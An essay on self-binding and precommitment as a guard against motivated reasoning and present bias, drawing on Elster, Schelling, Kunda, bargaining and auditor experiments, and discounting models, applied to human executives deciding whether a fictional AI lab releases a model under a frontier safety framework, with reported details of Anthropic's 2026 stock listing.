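# Self-binding as a protection against biased judgement at the moment of decision

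## What self-binding is and what it is meant to prevent

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make a later choice impossible, less attractive or already settled, because one distrusts the judgement one will have when the time comes. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have developed the idea mostly since the 1950s, but their standard example comes from Book XII of the *Odyssey*. Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin) must sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. The enchantress Circe tells him beforehand that his crew should plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

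The arrangement works because Odysseus gives the order before he hears the song, while he can still think clearly. He also knows the danger, because Circe has warned him that the man who sails up "unsuspecting" never gets home. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) quotes her warning at the head of his essay *The intimate contest for self-command*. Odysseus also has a crew who will ignore his later orders, since the wax keeps them from hearing the song and it cannot affect their judgement. If they could hear it, they would have untied him or steered for the rocks.

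In a passage that the social theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza points out that the crew obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his orders and threats, and that Ulysses had the good sense to thank them afterwards.

### What counts as self-binding

Elster gave the idea its most influential definition in an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on whether constitutions can bind, sets out its five conditions:

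1. The person makes a decision at an earlier time, t1, in order to raise the probability of making another decision at a later time, t2.
2. If the early act changes the options open at t2, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one.
3. The early act must set off some causal process in the outside world.
4. The early act must meet less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
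5. Binding must be something the person does, as opposed to something the person fails to do.

The condition about the outside world rules out what Elster calls "decisions to decide", such as resolving to be strong next time. Someone whose will has failed repeatedly has little reason to rely on it again.

Verbeek (2007) gives a tighter version of the condition about options, requiring that those left at t2 be a proper subset of those the person would otherwise have had, so that binding removes options and adds none. The two versions give different results for a smoker who tells his friends that he has quit. Elster counts the announcement as binding because, although the smoker can still smoke, he can no longer do so without sarcastic comments. But smoking *with* sarcastic comments is a new option, so on a strict reading of Verbeek's version the announcement is not binding. That seems wrong,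 given that Elster thought changing the rewards in this way was among the most important methods available.

Even the looser wording does not easily cover a test fixed in advance. Writing down in January what will count as failure in March settles a question early, but it removes no option and need not make any option harder to take. When the worry is about judgement, the broader definition is more useful than Elster's because it covers questions already settled as well as options made impossible or harder to take.

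An ordinary plan also concerns future behaviour, but the planner doesn't object to what he will later want, whereas someone binding himself does. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of a hotel room. A guest who knows he will want to watch the late film normally makes sure that the room has a television, but a guest who is binding himself asks for a room without one for the same reason. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

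A promise needs a recipient, and the recipient can release the person who made it. Schelling explains that a promise to oneself, which he calls a vow (a term from the legal scholar Charles Fried), therefore has no legal standing. Someone who vows to quit smoking can cancel the vow whenever he wants a cigarette. In the America Schelling describes, a guest at a weight-loss camp cannot legally bind the management to hold him once he asks to leave. He can bind himself by enlisting in the Army, because the Army has its own interest in holding him to the contract. So a promise can serve as a binding device, but it is a weak one if the recipient will readily release the person who made it.

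Commitment can also be a bargaining tactic, as Schelling describes in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). If a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer binds himself to influence the seller, like someone making a threat he cannot withdraw, and not because he distrusts his own judgement. The bet therefore works only if the seller knows about it, whereas Odysseus's ropes hold him whether or not the Sirens notice them.

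Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces how Schelling began applying the tactics of international conflict to self-control in the mid-1970s, after he joined a committee on substance abuse. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls the first use strategic precommitment and the second nonstrategic. One act can serve both purposes. For example, a company's public pledge may restrain its own executives and also reassure a regulator. The seller can defeat the house-buyer's bet by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Self-binding has the same weakness when it rests on a contract, because the commitment holds only as long as the other party refuses to renegotiate.

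Self-binding requires a person to foresee a lapse and act on that forecast. Outside constraint can produce the same behaviour without self-binding. In a discussion of procrastination, Schelling tells of a visitor who marvelled at the shelves of work published by the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Lukács explained that the secret was house arrest. The story suggests that constraint can be effective, but Lukács had not arranged his own confinement. Similarly, a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident has not bound herself.

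### Changed preferences and distorted judgement

Larkfield is a fictional AI laboratory. In the last week of each quarter, its five executives, all of whom own shares, decide whether to release the newest model. Before they meet, a safety team has the model attempt 50 simulated break-ins to computer networks. In January, when no launch is near, the executives agree that if a model completes ten or more, they will hold it back until they have stronger protections against misuse. In March the new model completes 12, but a rival has just launched a competing product, and the executives release the model anyway.

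They may have done so because their preferences changed. In that case, they still accept that 12 is over the limit and that the danger is what they thought it was in January, but they now care more about the revenue. The economist Robert Strotz began the formal study of this pattern in a 1955 paper. Schelling defines it as a case in which a person's preferences about an act have changed by the time he acts, and he would choose differently if he could decide in advance. For example, he may want not to eat dessert tonight but know that he will want it when the time comes.

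But the same release can happen without anyone's preferences changing. Nobody at Larkfield wants to release a dangerous model, and nobody proposes raising the limit. Someone points out that three of the 12 break-ins succeeded only because the simulated networks ran outdated software, and that excluding them reduces the count to nine. The executives find this argument convincing, and it may be correct. If anything has gone wrong, it is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

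Distorted judgement is much harder to notice in oneself than shifted preferences. An executive whose preferences have shifted can remember what she decided in January and notice that the revenue tempts her to go against it. If her judgement is distorted, she notices no such conflict, because her aim is the same as before, the point about outdated software is a real one, and a bad reason that persuades her feels the same as a good one. Examining the argument more closely may not help, since she checks it with the same judgement that accepted it. It is more revealing to ask whether anyone would have searched the simulated networks for flaws that made the test too *hard* if the model had completed nine break-ins.

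Schelling comes close to this in his 1980 essay, when he describes a person who loses his temper and, if challenged, says that his behaviour is exactly what the situation demands. Such a person knows what he is doing but not that it is wrong for the occasion. Schelling's own smoking rule failed in a similar way. He allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, which led to "tortured reasoning" on Thanksgiving afternoon and on westbound flights where it stayed afternoon, and to a lot of token sandwiches on the way home from skiing. His craving led him to stretch the meaning of "evening meal". Real cases often combine the two failures in this way.

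The difference between the two failures also matters because the earlier self does not have the same claim to be right in both. Schelling's hard case for changed preferences is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three seamen hold Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg to save his life, and Ahab pleads with them to stop. Schelling first thought the case was easy, and that in Ahab's place he would thank the men afterwards. Then he noticed that he was reaching this view while in no pain himself. He ended up doubting that he could weigh an hour of agony against a life at all, and thought he was just taking sides.

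Distorted judgement usually concerns a question of fact. Larkfield's model either makes break-ins easier for criminals or it does not, so we can say that a biased reading of the test is worse than an unbiased one without choosing between two sets of values. But the executives know more in March than they did in January. If the software really was outdated, holding to the limit means ignoring true and relevant evidence. Much of the case for flexibility is that the later self may be better informed even if its judgement is worse.

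### Four kinds of device

Circe speaks only of enchantment, which could mean either failure. The difference does not matter for her purposes, because once a device has *removed the option*, the person's wants and beliefs cannot bring it back. Schelling mentions a corporate dining room that takes lunch orders at 9:30 in the morning, when resolve is high, and serves nothing else at noon. The drawback is that the option stays gone even if circumstances change. According to Rothwell's account of the 1979 book, Elster thought this method was either unavailable or too great a sacrifice in most actual cases. Larkfield could remove the option only by something as drastic as deleting the model.

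*Attaching a penalty*, such as a forfeited bet or the scorn of friends, leaves the option open. The penalty can hold someone whose preferences have changed if it outweighs the temptation, but it does much less against distorted judgement. Executives who sincerely believe that the count is nine do not expect to be penalised for breaking a limit of ten, because they do not think they are breaking it. Sánchez-Cuenca finds that economists and political scientists typically use "commitment" to mean restricting one's discretion or imposing costs on oneself. Neither makes a person read the evidence more accurately.

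*Settling the question or its test beforehand* is meant to prevent this. Larkfield's executives could write down in January which networks count, how to score a partial break-in and what they will do at ten. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording the hypothesis, the test and the criteria before they see results. The wording must leave little room for reinterpretation, which is why Schelling prefers zero cigarettes to any flexible ration. But a settled test doesn't enforce itself, so executives who have stopped caring about the limit can understand it and still ignore it.

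The last kind is *giving the decision to someone else*, as Odysseus did with his crew and a drinker does when he hands a friend his car keys. A Ulysses contract is an arrangement in which a person authorises others in advance to hold him to a choice that he may later try to revoke. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that the car keys are a clear case of binding oneself, because the outcome depends on what the friend decides later that night. He imagines a party at which the drinker's infant falls ill and everyone else is drunk or has no licence. Rothwell replies that the device is meant to take control away from the drinker, and that it can work as designed and still produce a bad result. That seems right as a matter of definition, but Waldron's example is still a reason to choose a delegate who does not face the same temptation and can recognise an emergency. For Larkfield that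 would mean, at the least, a reviewer who owns no shares and understands the tests.

### Binding oneself and binding other people

In the 1979 book, Elster suggested, almost in passing, that periodic elections could be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. Many writers have described constitutions in the same terms. Elster (2000) retracted much of this in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*. He credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He adds that Ulysses also constrained other men, by putting wax in their ears.

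He had two reasons, which Rothwell lays out. First, a person has a part that can plan ahead and restrain the impulsive parts, but no group in a society has an inherent claim to speak for the whole. The people who write a constitution therefore mostly restrain opponents and later generations. Second, a constitution may fail to bind anyone. An individual can hand his keys to someone else, but a society has almost nobody outside it who can enforce its constitution, and even the International Monetary Fund can only make the consequences of a breach worse.

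Rothwell thinks that Elster conceded too much. Elster had earlier counted making an act less attractive as a form of binding, and if sarcastic comments can bind a smoker, the threat of a constitutional crisis can presumably bind a parliament. Rothwell also argues that people can have commitments they never chose. That may be true, but such commitments are not *self*-binding, so Elster's correction stands on that point.

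A company resembles Ulysses in that outsiders, including courts, regulators and customers with contracts, could hold it to its commitments. It also resembles a nation, because the people who write its rules are often not the people the rules will restrain. When Larkfield's five executives set a limit on their own decision in March, they bind themselves. If all five leave, their successors may fairly ask why they should regard the inherited limit as their own.

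### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. For each ability, it sets a capability threshold, the level at which its ordinary precautions no longer suffice. Larkfield's ten break-ins out of 50 is a simple example. Staff then test their models, and when one reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to apply the stronger safeguards it listed in advance. These might be tighter security to prevent theft of the model's files, or filters that block dangerous requests. In a pause commitment, the company promises that if those safeguards are not ready, it will stop training or releasing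 models until they are.

Of the four devices, a framework relies mostly on a test settled beforehand. Publishing it discourages breaches to some degree, since outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the text. The company can still release the model, and the decision passes to someone else only if the framework gives outsiders a say that the executives cannot overrule. A threshold expressed as a count leaves less to argue about than one such as "meaningful help to a novice", but dangerous abilities cannot always be counted. The company can usually rewrite its framework, too. The pause commitment is likely to be the hardest to keep, because it takes effect just when the company has a capable model, its safeguards are late and, quite possibly, a rival does not intend to wait.

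## How money and career bias expert judgement

Larkfield's executives could have sincerely accepted the argument about outdated software. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how this happens.

### How a wanted conclusion steers the reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes between wanting the right answer to a question, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), and wanting a particular answer (a directional goal). Kunda's main claim is that people with directional goals still try to be rational. They accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a disinterested observer, and the bias enters while they are building that case.

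Money and career interests first affect what experts look for. Kunda, Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong led some subjects to believe that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. When asked to recall their own past behaviour, those who now valued introversion tended to recall introverted episodes first, and they recalled more of them. They didn't need to invent anything, because most people have some memories of both kinds. Similarly, a Larkfield executive who wants to launch will readily remember that three of the networks ran old software, but she may not remember that the lab used the same networks last quarter and nobody complained.

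Kunda argues that wanting a particular conclusion influences which facts and which rules for weighing evidence come to mind, including when people evaluate scientific evidence. A wish can therefore change how strictly someone tests a result. For example, "success against an unrealistic target proves little" and "a model that beats weak networks now will probably beat stronger ones soon" are both sensible rules, but they can lead to opposite judgements of the same result.

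People's wishes can also determine when they stop searching. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed that people reason in much the same way whatever they want to believe, but that their reasoning "freezes" at different points. At Larkfield, a welcome count would have ended the search for flaws. Kunda accepts that this happens but thinks a wish can also make people think for longer and draw on different beliefs.

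This bias has limits. In a related experiment, extraverts who learned that introversion was beneficial rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still well above the introverts. If Larkfield's model had completed 40 break-ins, no argument about old software would have brought the count below ten. Bias causes more trouble when results are close and standards are vague. Kunda cites a study by David Dunning and two colleagues in which people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear ones. This tendency weakened when the researchers supplied a specific definition. That is decent evidence for writing definitions down, although rating oneself is very different from judging a safety test.

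People in this position feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, and that they might have justified the opposite conclusion with the rest. Expertise and careful thought don't fully protect against this. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan cites research showing that goals can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning.

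Asking people to be careful can help, but the request has to come early. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, subjects who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less of certain biases, but only if they learned of this requirement before they saw the evidence. Subjects who learned of it afterwards, but before giving their judgement, did no better than those with no such requirement. These subjects had no stake in the answer, so the finding may not carry over to people who do. If it does, a chief executive who asks everyone to be honest at the start of the March meeting is asking too late, assuming they have all read the results.

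### Learning one's interest before or after the evidence

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people in most of this research might have reached flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wished them to be true. One way around this problem is to assign interests at random, so that people with opposite interests start with similar beliefs. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, and also varied when people learned what their interest was.

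*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by the economist David Autor (2006), describes an experiment in which subjects worked in pairs on a real Texas case. A motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000. One subject played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had read them. Each subject wrote down what a fair settlement would be from a neutral standpoint, then guessed what the judge in the case had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

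The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10, and each $1 stood for $10,000 in the case. Both sides submitted bids every five minutes, and if the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Each round without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the defendant paid the judge's award of $30,560 and each side owed $25,000 in fees. Fees then took $5 of the original $10, leaving the plaintiff with about 56 cents and the defendant with about $4.44.

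In one condition, pairs learned their roles at the start, then read the testimony and made their two judgements as plaintiff or defendant. In the other, pairs read the testimony and made their judgements first, and learned their roles just before negotiating. When they bargained, everyone knew their side and had the same money at stake. The groups differed only in whether they had known their side while reading.

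Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results "largely in line" with the original. Autor adds that once the analysis controls for how differently the two sides saw the case, the timing of the role no longer seems to matter. We should expect this if knowing the role early made settlement less likely by biasing how people read the testimony.

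The researchers hypothesized that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The result is probably the most direct experimental support for settling a question early. People who judged the case before they had a side then had a reason to revise their view, but apparently they didn't revise it much, or at least not enough to cause as many failures.

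A later experiment with the same case, however, found a remedy that worked even after participants had read the materials. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) recruited 98 business students, who all knew their role before reading, and then had half of them list the weaknesses in their own side's arguments.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
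| Settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one pair that had it. The samples are small, and some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, but the effect is large and suggests that binding is not the only way to counter a biased reading. Larkfield might get some of the same benefit by requiring each executive to write out the best case against release before the vote.

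Telling people about the bias did not reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and her co-authors describe, disputants who had been warned expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Self-binding depends on people predicting their own lapses, so those who believe that only others are biased won't bind themselves.

Experiments with students bargaining over $10 may not show how experienced professionals judge when their careers are at stake. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Those negotiators were experienced, but the study was not an experiment, and Autor notes that the negotiators may have been making strategic statements. A union that cites well-paid districts as the fair comparison might believe the comparison is fair,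 or might say so only to get a better deal.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

Stronger evidence about working professionals comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. There were protections on paper: an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

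Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 plants. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
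- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits.
- From the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to how well the original readings matched the repeats.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to file such a report. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

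Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where their income did not depend on pleasing the plant. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

We can't tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all four. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay in the second year helped separately. A reviewer for Larkfield may therefore need more than independence, since the reviewers in Gujarat also had a decent fee and somebody checking their work.

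### Do the experts know what they are doing?

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat looks like plain lying rather than motivated reasoning, since biased recall would not persuade an auditor that he had taken a water sample when he hadn't. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the researchers estimate a proper audit would cost at most plants. The researchers conclude that auditors often skipped measurements and presumably based the reported figures on something else.

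In work that Duflo and colleagues cite, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and others argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, even if they mean to. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, since an unconscious bias could also fade when the client stops paying. They show that changing who paid the auditors and who checked their work made a large difference, whatever the auditors were thinking.

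The bargaining experiments are harder to explain as lying. A plaintiff who knowingly inflated her guess of the award gave up a chance at the $1 bonus, which was worth as much to her as an extra $10,000 in the settlement. Yet across the experiments, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. And if bargaining tactics alone explained the failures to settle, it should not have mattered when people learned their role, because those who learned it earlier and those who learned it later had the same reasons to bluff once bargaining began.

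Experts sometimes lie about the evidence and sometimes sincerely misread it. Larkfield would need random checks like those in Gujarat, with a penalty for failing them, to guard against someone who knowingly reports a false reading. It probably cannot tell in advance which of the two its executives will do, so it has reason to combine such checks with a test settled beforehand.

### When deciding early helps

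The experiment on role timing compares people who have an interest with people who don't have one yet. Larkfield's executives, however, own shares in January, when they write the rule, as well as in March. If the shares bias them, they might set the limit at ten when a disinterested group would have chosen eight, and writing that number down would only preserve the mistake.

So deciding early helps only if the pull on judgement grows as the reward gets nearer, and grows by enough to outweigh what people learn in the meantime. Suppose that in January the executives' interest makes the limit two break-ins too lenient, and that not yet knowing how the test behaves adds an error of three, for a total of five. By March they understand the test better, and that second error has shrunk to one. If their interest still distorts the judgement by only two, the March total is three and they should have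 waited. The January rule wins only if the pull in March is worth more than four. (Real errors can partly cancel, so this is just a way to see what has to be compared.)

Even if the executives want the launch just as much in January, a rule set then may also be less biased because they don't yet know which excuse they will need. They can set a generous limit, but outsiders can see it and object. They can't tailor the definition of a break-in to a result that doesn't exist yet. By March, a single overlooked detail about three networks is enough to excuse the result.

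None of these experiments measured whether the pull grows over weeks or months as a reward approaches. I think a launch next week is probably more distracting than one next year, but the size of the effect in a company is unknown.

### Shares, vesting and the Anthropic listing

AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity usually vests, so employees earn it in instalments and lose the unearned part if they leave. While a company is private, its shares can be hard to sell. A stock market listing gives them a public price that changes by the minute and eventually lets their owners sell.

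Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and that the listing was expected to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, so nearly all of the founders' wealth in the company still depends on the future share price.

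The rules on selling determine when the share price matters most. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, and that the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% must wait up to 365 days. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An employee with 20,000 shares could therefore sell at most 2,000 of them, when all 20,000 were worth about $1.94 million at the first day's closing price of $97.17. If the price falls by a tenth before she can sell the other 18,000, she loses about $175,000 on those shares.

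Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders some room to put safety ahead of the share price. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them, and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly (finanzen.net, *Anthropic-IPO*, 2026). But the founders' votes don't protect their judgement from the influence of their own shares, and a duty to weigh two interests leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning.

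The holdings and the selling rules are documented, but the claim that they distort anyone's reading of a safety test is an inference from studies of auditors, students and negotiators. None of the studies above included AI staff. It is also uncertain whether any bias would favour release or caution. A quick release may raise the share price, but a serious accident could make it collapse, and a founder who can't sell for a year has good reason to fear an accident.

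KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, soon after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. This is evidence against the view that share wealth simply overrides caution. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bias, since we don't know what the delay cost Anthropic or how long a disinterested person would have chosen.

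If a payout influences people more as it gets closer, its influence on ordinary Anthropic employees should be strongest in the weeks before the 180-day limit ends, around the middle of May 2027. OpenAI's staff may face a similar period soon, as The Paypers reports that the company could go public as early as 2027.

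## Three ways to plan when you expect your preferences to change

Economists model a reward that becomes more tempting as it gets closer by weighting it according to how soon it will arrive. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who works out the best way to spend his money over the coming years, and concluded that he generally would not follow his own plan, even if everything turned out as he expected.

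A person might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday or because it is soon. The birthday matters equally whenever he thinks about it, but the day gets closer, and a plan that looked best from far off can stop looking best. Strotz showed that plans reliably survive this only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate. In that case, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so he has no reason to change how he divided his money between the two years. Strotz suspected that most people are born giving extra weight to whatever is nearest.

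### Three choosers on one decision tree

Ulysses first chooses whether to sail tied to the mast or untied. If he sails untied, he chooses again when he hears the Sirens, either to stay on their island or to continue home. Before he leaves, he most wants to hear the song untied and then sail home. Sailing home tied to the mast is second best, and staying on the island is worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes three ways of reasoning about a decision tree like this one.

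| Chooser | First choice | When he hears the song | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Sails untied, expecting to continue home | Stays | The island |
| Sophisticated | Has the crew tie him up | Has no choice left | Home, with some humiliation |
| Resolute | Sails untied, planning to continue home | Continues, because that was the plan | Home, with no humiliation |

The naive chooser assumes that he can follow any path on the decision tree. The sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice, predicts what he will want by then, and rules out the paths he won't follow. The economist Peter Hammond contrasted these two in the 1970s. In a 1990 book, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third, the resolute chooser, who makes a plan and keeps to it even when his preferences change.

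Strotz had already described two strategies for people who foresee the problem. They can precommit or, if they have no way to do so, practise "consistent planning", which means rejecting every plan they know they will abandon and picking the best of the rest.

Resolute Ulysses gets the best result, but it is doubtful that he could exist. The song changes his wishes so completely that he can't count on sticking to his plan. Defenders of resolute choice are mostly thinking of people whose preferences stay the same over time but violate one of the standard axioms about risk. Resoluteness is more plausible for a dieter or an executive, who can still remember the plan and act on it.

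### Why foresight alone can make things worse

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a formula that reduces the extra pull of the present to one number, β (beta). It is a simplified form of what psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. The value a person puts today on a series of payoffs is:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. The factor δ (delta) applies ordinary discounting at a constant rate, and β multiplies every payoff that isn't immediate. A person is consistent over time if β equals 1 and present-biased if β is below 1.

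In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone can use a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order. They set δ at 1 and β at one half, so a film counts for half its value until its Saturday arrives.

| Saturday | Film tonight | What the naive chooser thinks waiting is worth | What the sophisticated chooser knows waiting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
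| 1 | 3 | Half of 13 = 6.5, so he waits | Half of 5 = 2.5, so he goes |
| 2 | 5 | Half of 13 = 6.5, so he waits | Half of 8 = 4, so he would go |
| 3 | 8 | Half of 13 = 6.5, so he goes | Half of 13 = 6.5, so he would go |

The naive chooser plans to see the last film until the third Saturday, when he chooses that day's film, worth 8, over the last one, which he then values at only 6.5. He ends up with 5 less than he planned.

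The sophisticated chooser works from the bottom of the table upwards. He knows he would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second, waiting would bring him the 8 rather than the 13. Half of 8 is less than 5, so he would give in then too. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore bring him only the 5, which is worth 2.5 to him now, so he sees the worst film, which is worth 3. He has predicted his own behaviour correctly all along.

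Each lapse he foresees makes waiting less valuable, and so causes an earlier lapse. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma that two people play a fixed number of times. Both expect betrayal in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Something similar could happen at Larkfield. If the executives are sure they will abandon their limit next quarter, they gain little by respecting it in this one.

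A binding device fixes the problem. Suppose the sophisticated chooser can arrange to pay a fine of 2 on the spot if he goes before the fourth Saturday. On the third Saturday, going is then worth 6 and waiting 6.5, so he waits, and he has no reason to go earlier either. On the first Saturday, he would give up as much as 3.5 for this, because it replaces a film worth 3 to him then with one worth 6.5. The naive chooser would see no reason to sign up, since he expects to wait anyway.

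Foresight does help when the unpleasant part comes first. In the companion example, the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that night's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and he counts future losses at half their value. The naive chooser keeps postponing because missing tonight's film always looks worse than missing next week's (3 against 2.5, then 5 against 4, then 8 against 6.5). He ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated chooser postpones once, but on the second Saturday he sees that any further delay would last until the fourth, so he writes the report and misses only the film worth 5.

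O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People who pay for alcohol clinics or savings clubs must expect to lapse, but smokers keep predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. Releasing a model is more like seeing the film than writing the report, because the revenue comes first and any harm comes later. When the reward comes first, it is dangerous to foresee a lapse but have no commitment device to prevent it.

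### The argument for keeping the plan

O'Donoghue and Rabin's model has no resolute chooser. In their paper, the person who sees the film worth 13 has a β of 1 and is never tempted. A resolute chooser with a β of one half is as tempted as the other two kinds of chooser. On the first Saturday, he values the last film at 6.5, more than any other, and plans to see it. On the third, he would rather see that day's film, worth 8, but he waits because he planned to.

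McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier argue that waiting is rational, and that he needs neither a fine nor a rope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives their reasoning, which we can lay out in steps:

1. We should judge a way of deliberating by how well it serves the concerns of the person who uses it.
2. Someone who always picks whatever act serves him best at that moment sometimes does worse, by his own standards, than someone who sticks to a plan he did well to adopt.
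3. So the best way of deliberating includes some resoluteness.
4. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it.
5. So keeping the plan can be rational even when another act would serve the person better at that moment.

The film example supports the second step, since resolute planning yields 13 and the alternatives yield 8 and 3. Critics have more reason to attack the fourth step. By the third Saturday, the planning is over and the person has two films to choose from. He prefers the one worth 8, so if he waits, he is choosing the one he likes less. Strotz took this view, and thought it irrational to obey a plan only because it was once the best one.

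Derek Parfit's story of an armed robbery gives another reason to doubt the fourth step. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and starts begging the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make the man's ravings rational. By the same logic, a person may benefit from being resolute even though some of the things a resolute person does are irrational. McClennen and Gauthier could answer that the drugged man isn't deliberating, whereas the resolute filmgoer is. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the filmgoer should give his old ranking more weight than his present one.

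The objection is less of a problem for the practical advice. A person who can keep plans this way sees the best film and spends nothing on commitment devices, whether or not we call him rational.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents an invented case that tests how far resoluteness should go. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

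Most people would gladly drink the toxin if drinking it earned them a million dollars, but the money is for intending at midnight to drink it the next afternoon. By that afternoon you either have the money or you don't, so drinking would only make you ill for a day. You can see this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you are confident you won't do.

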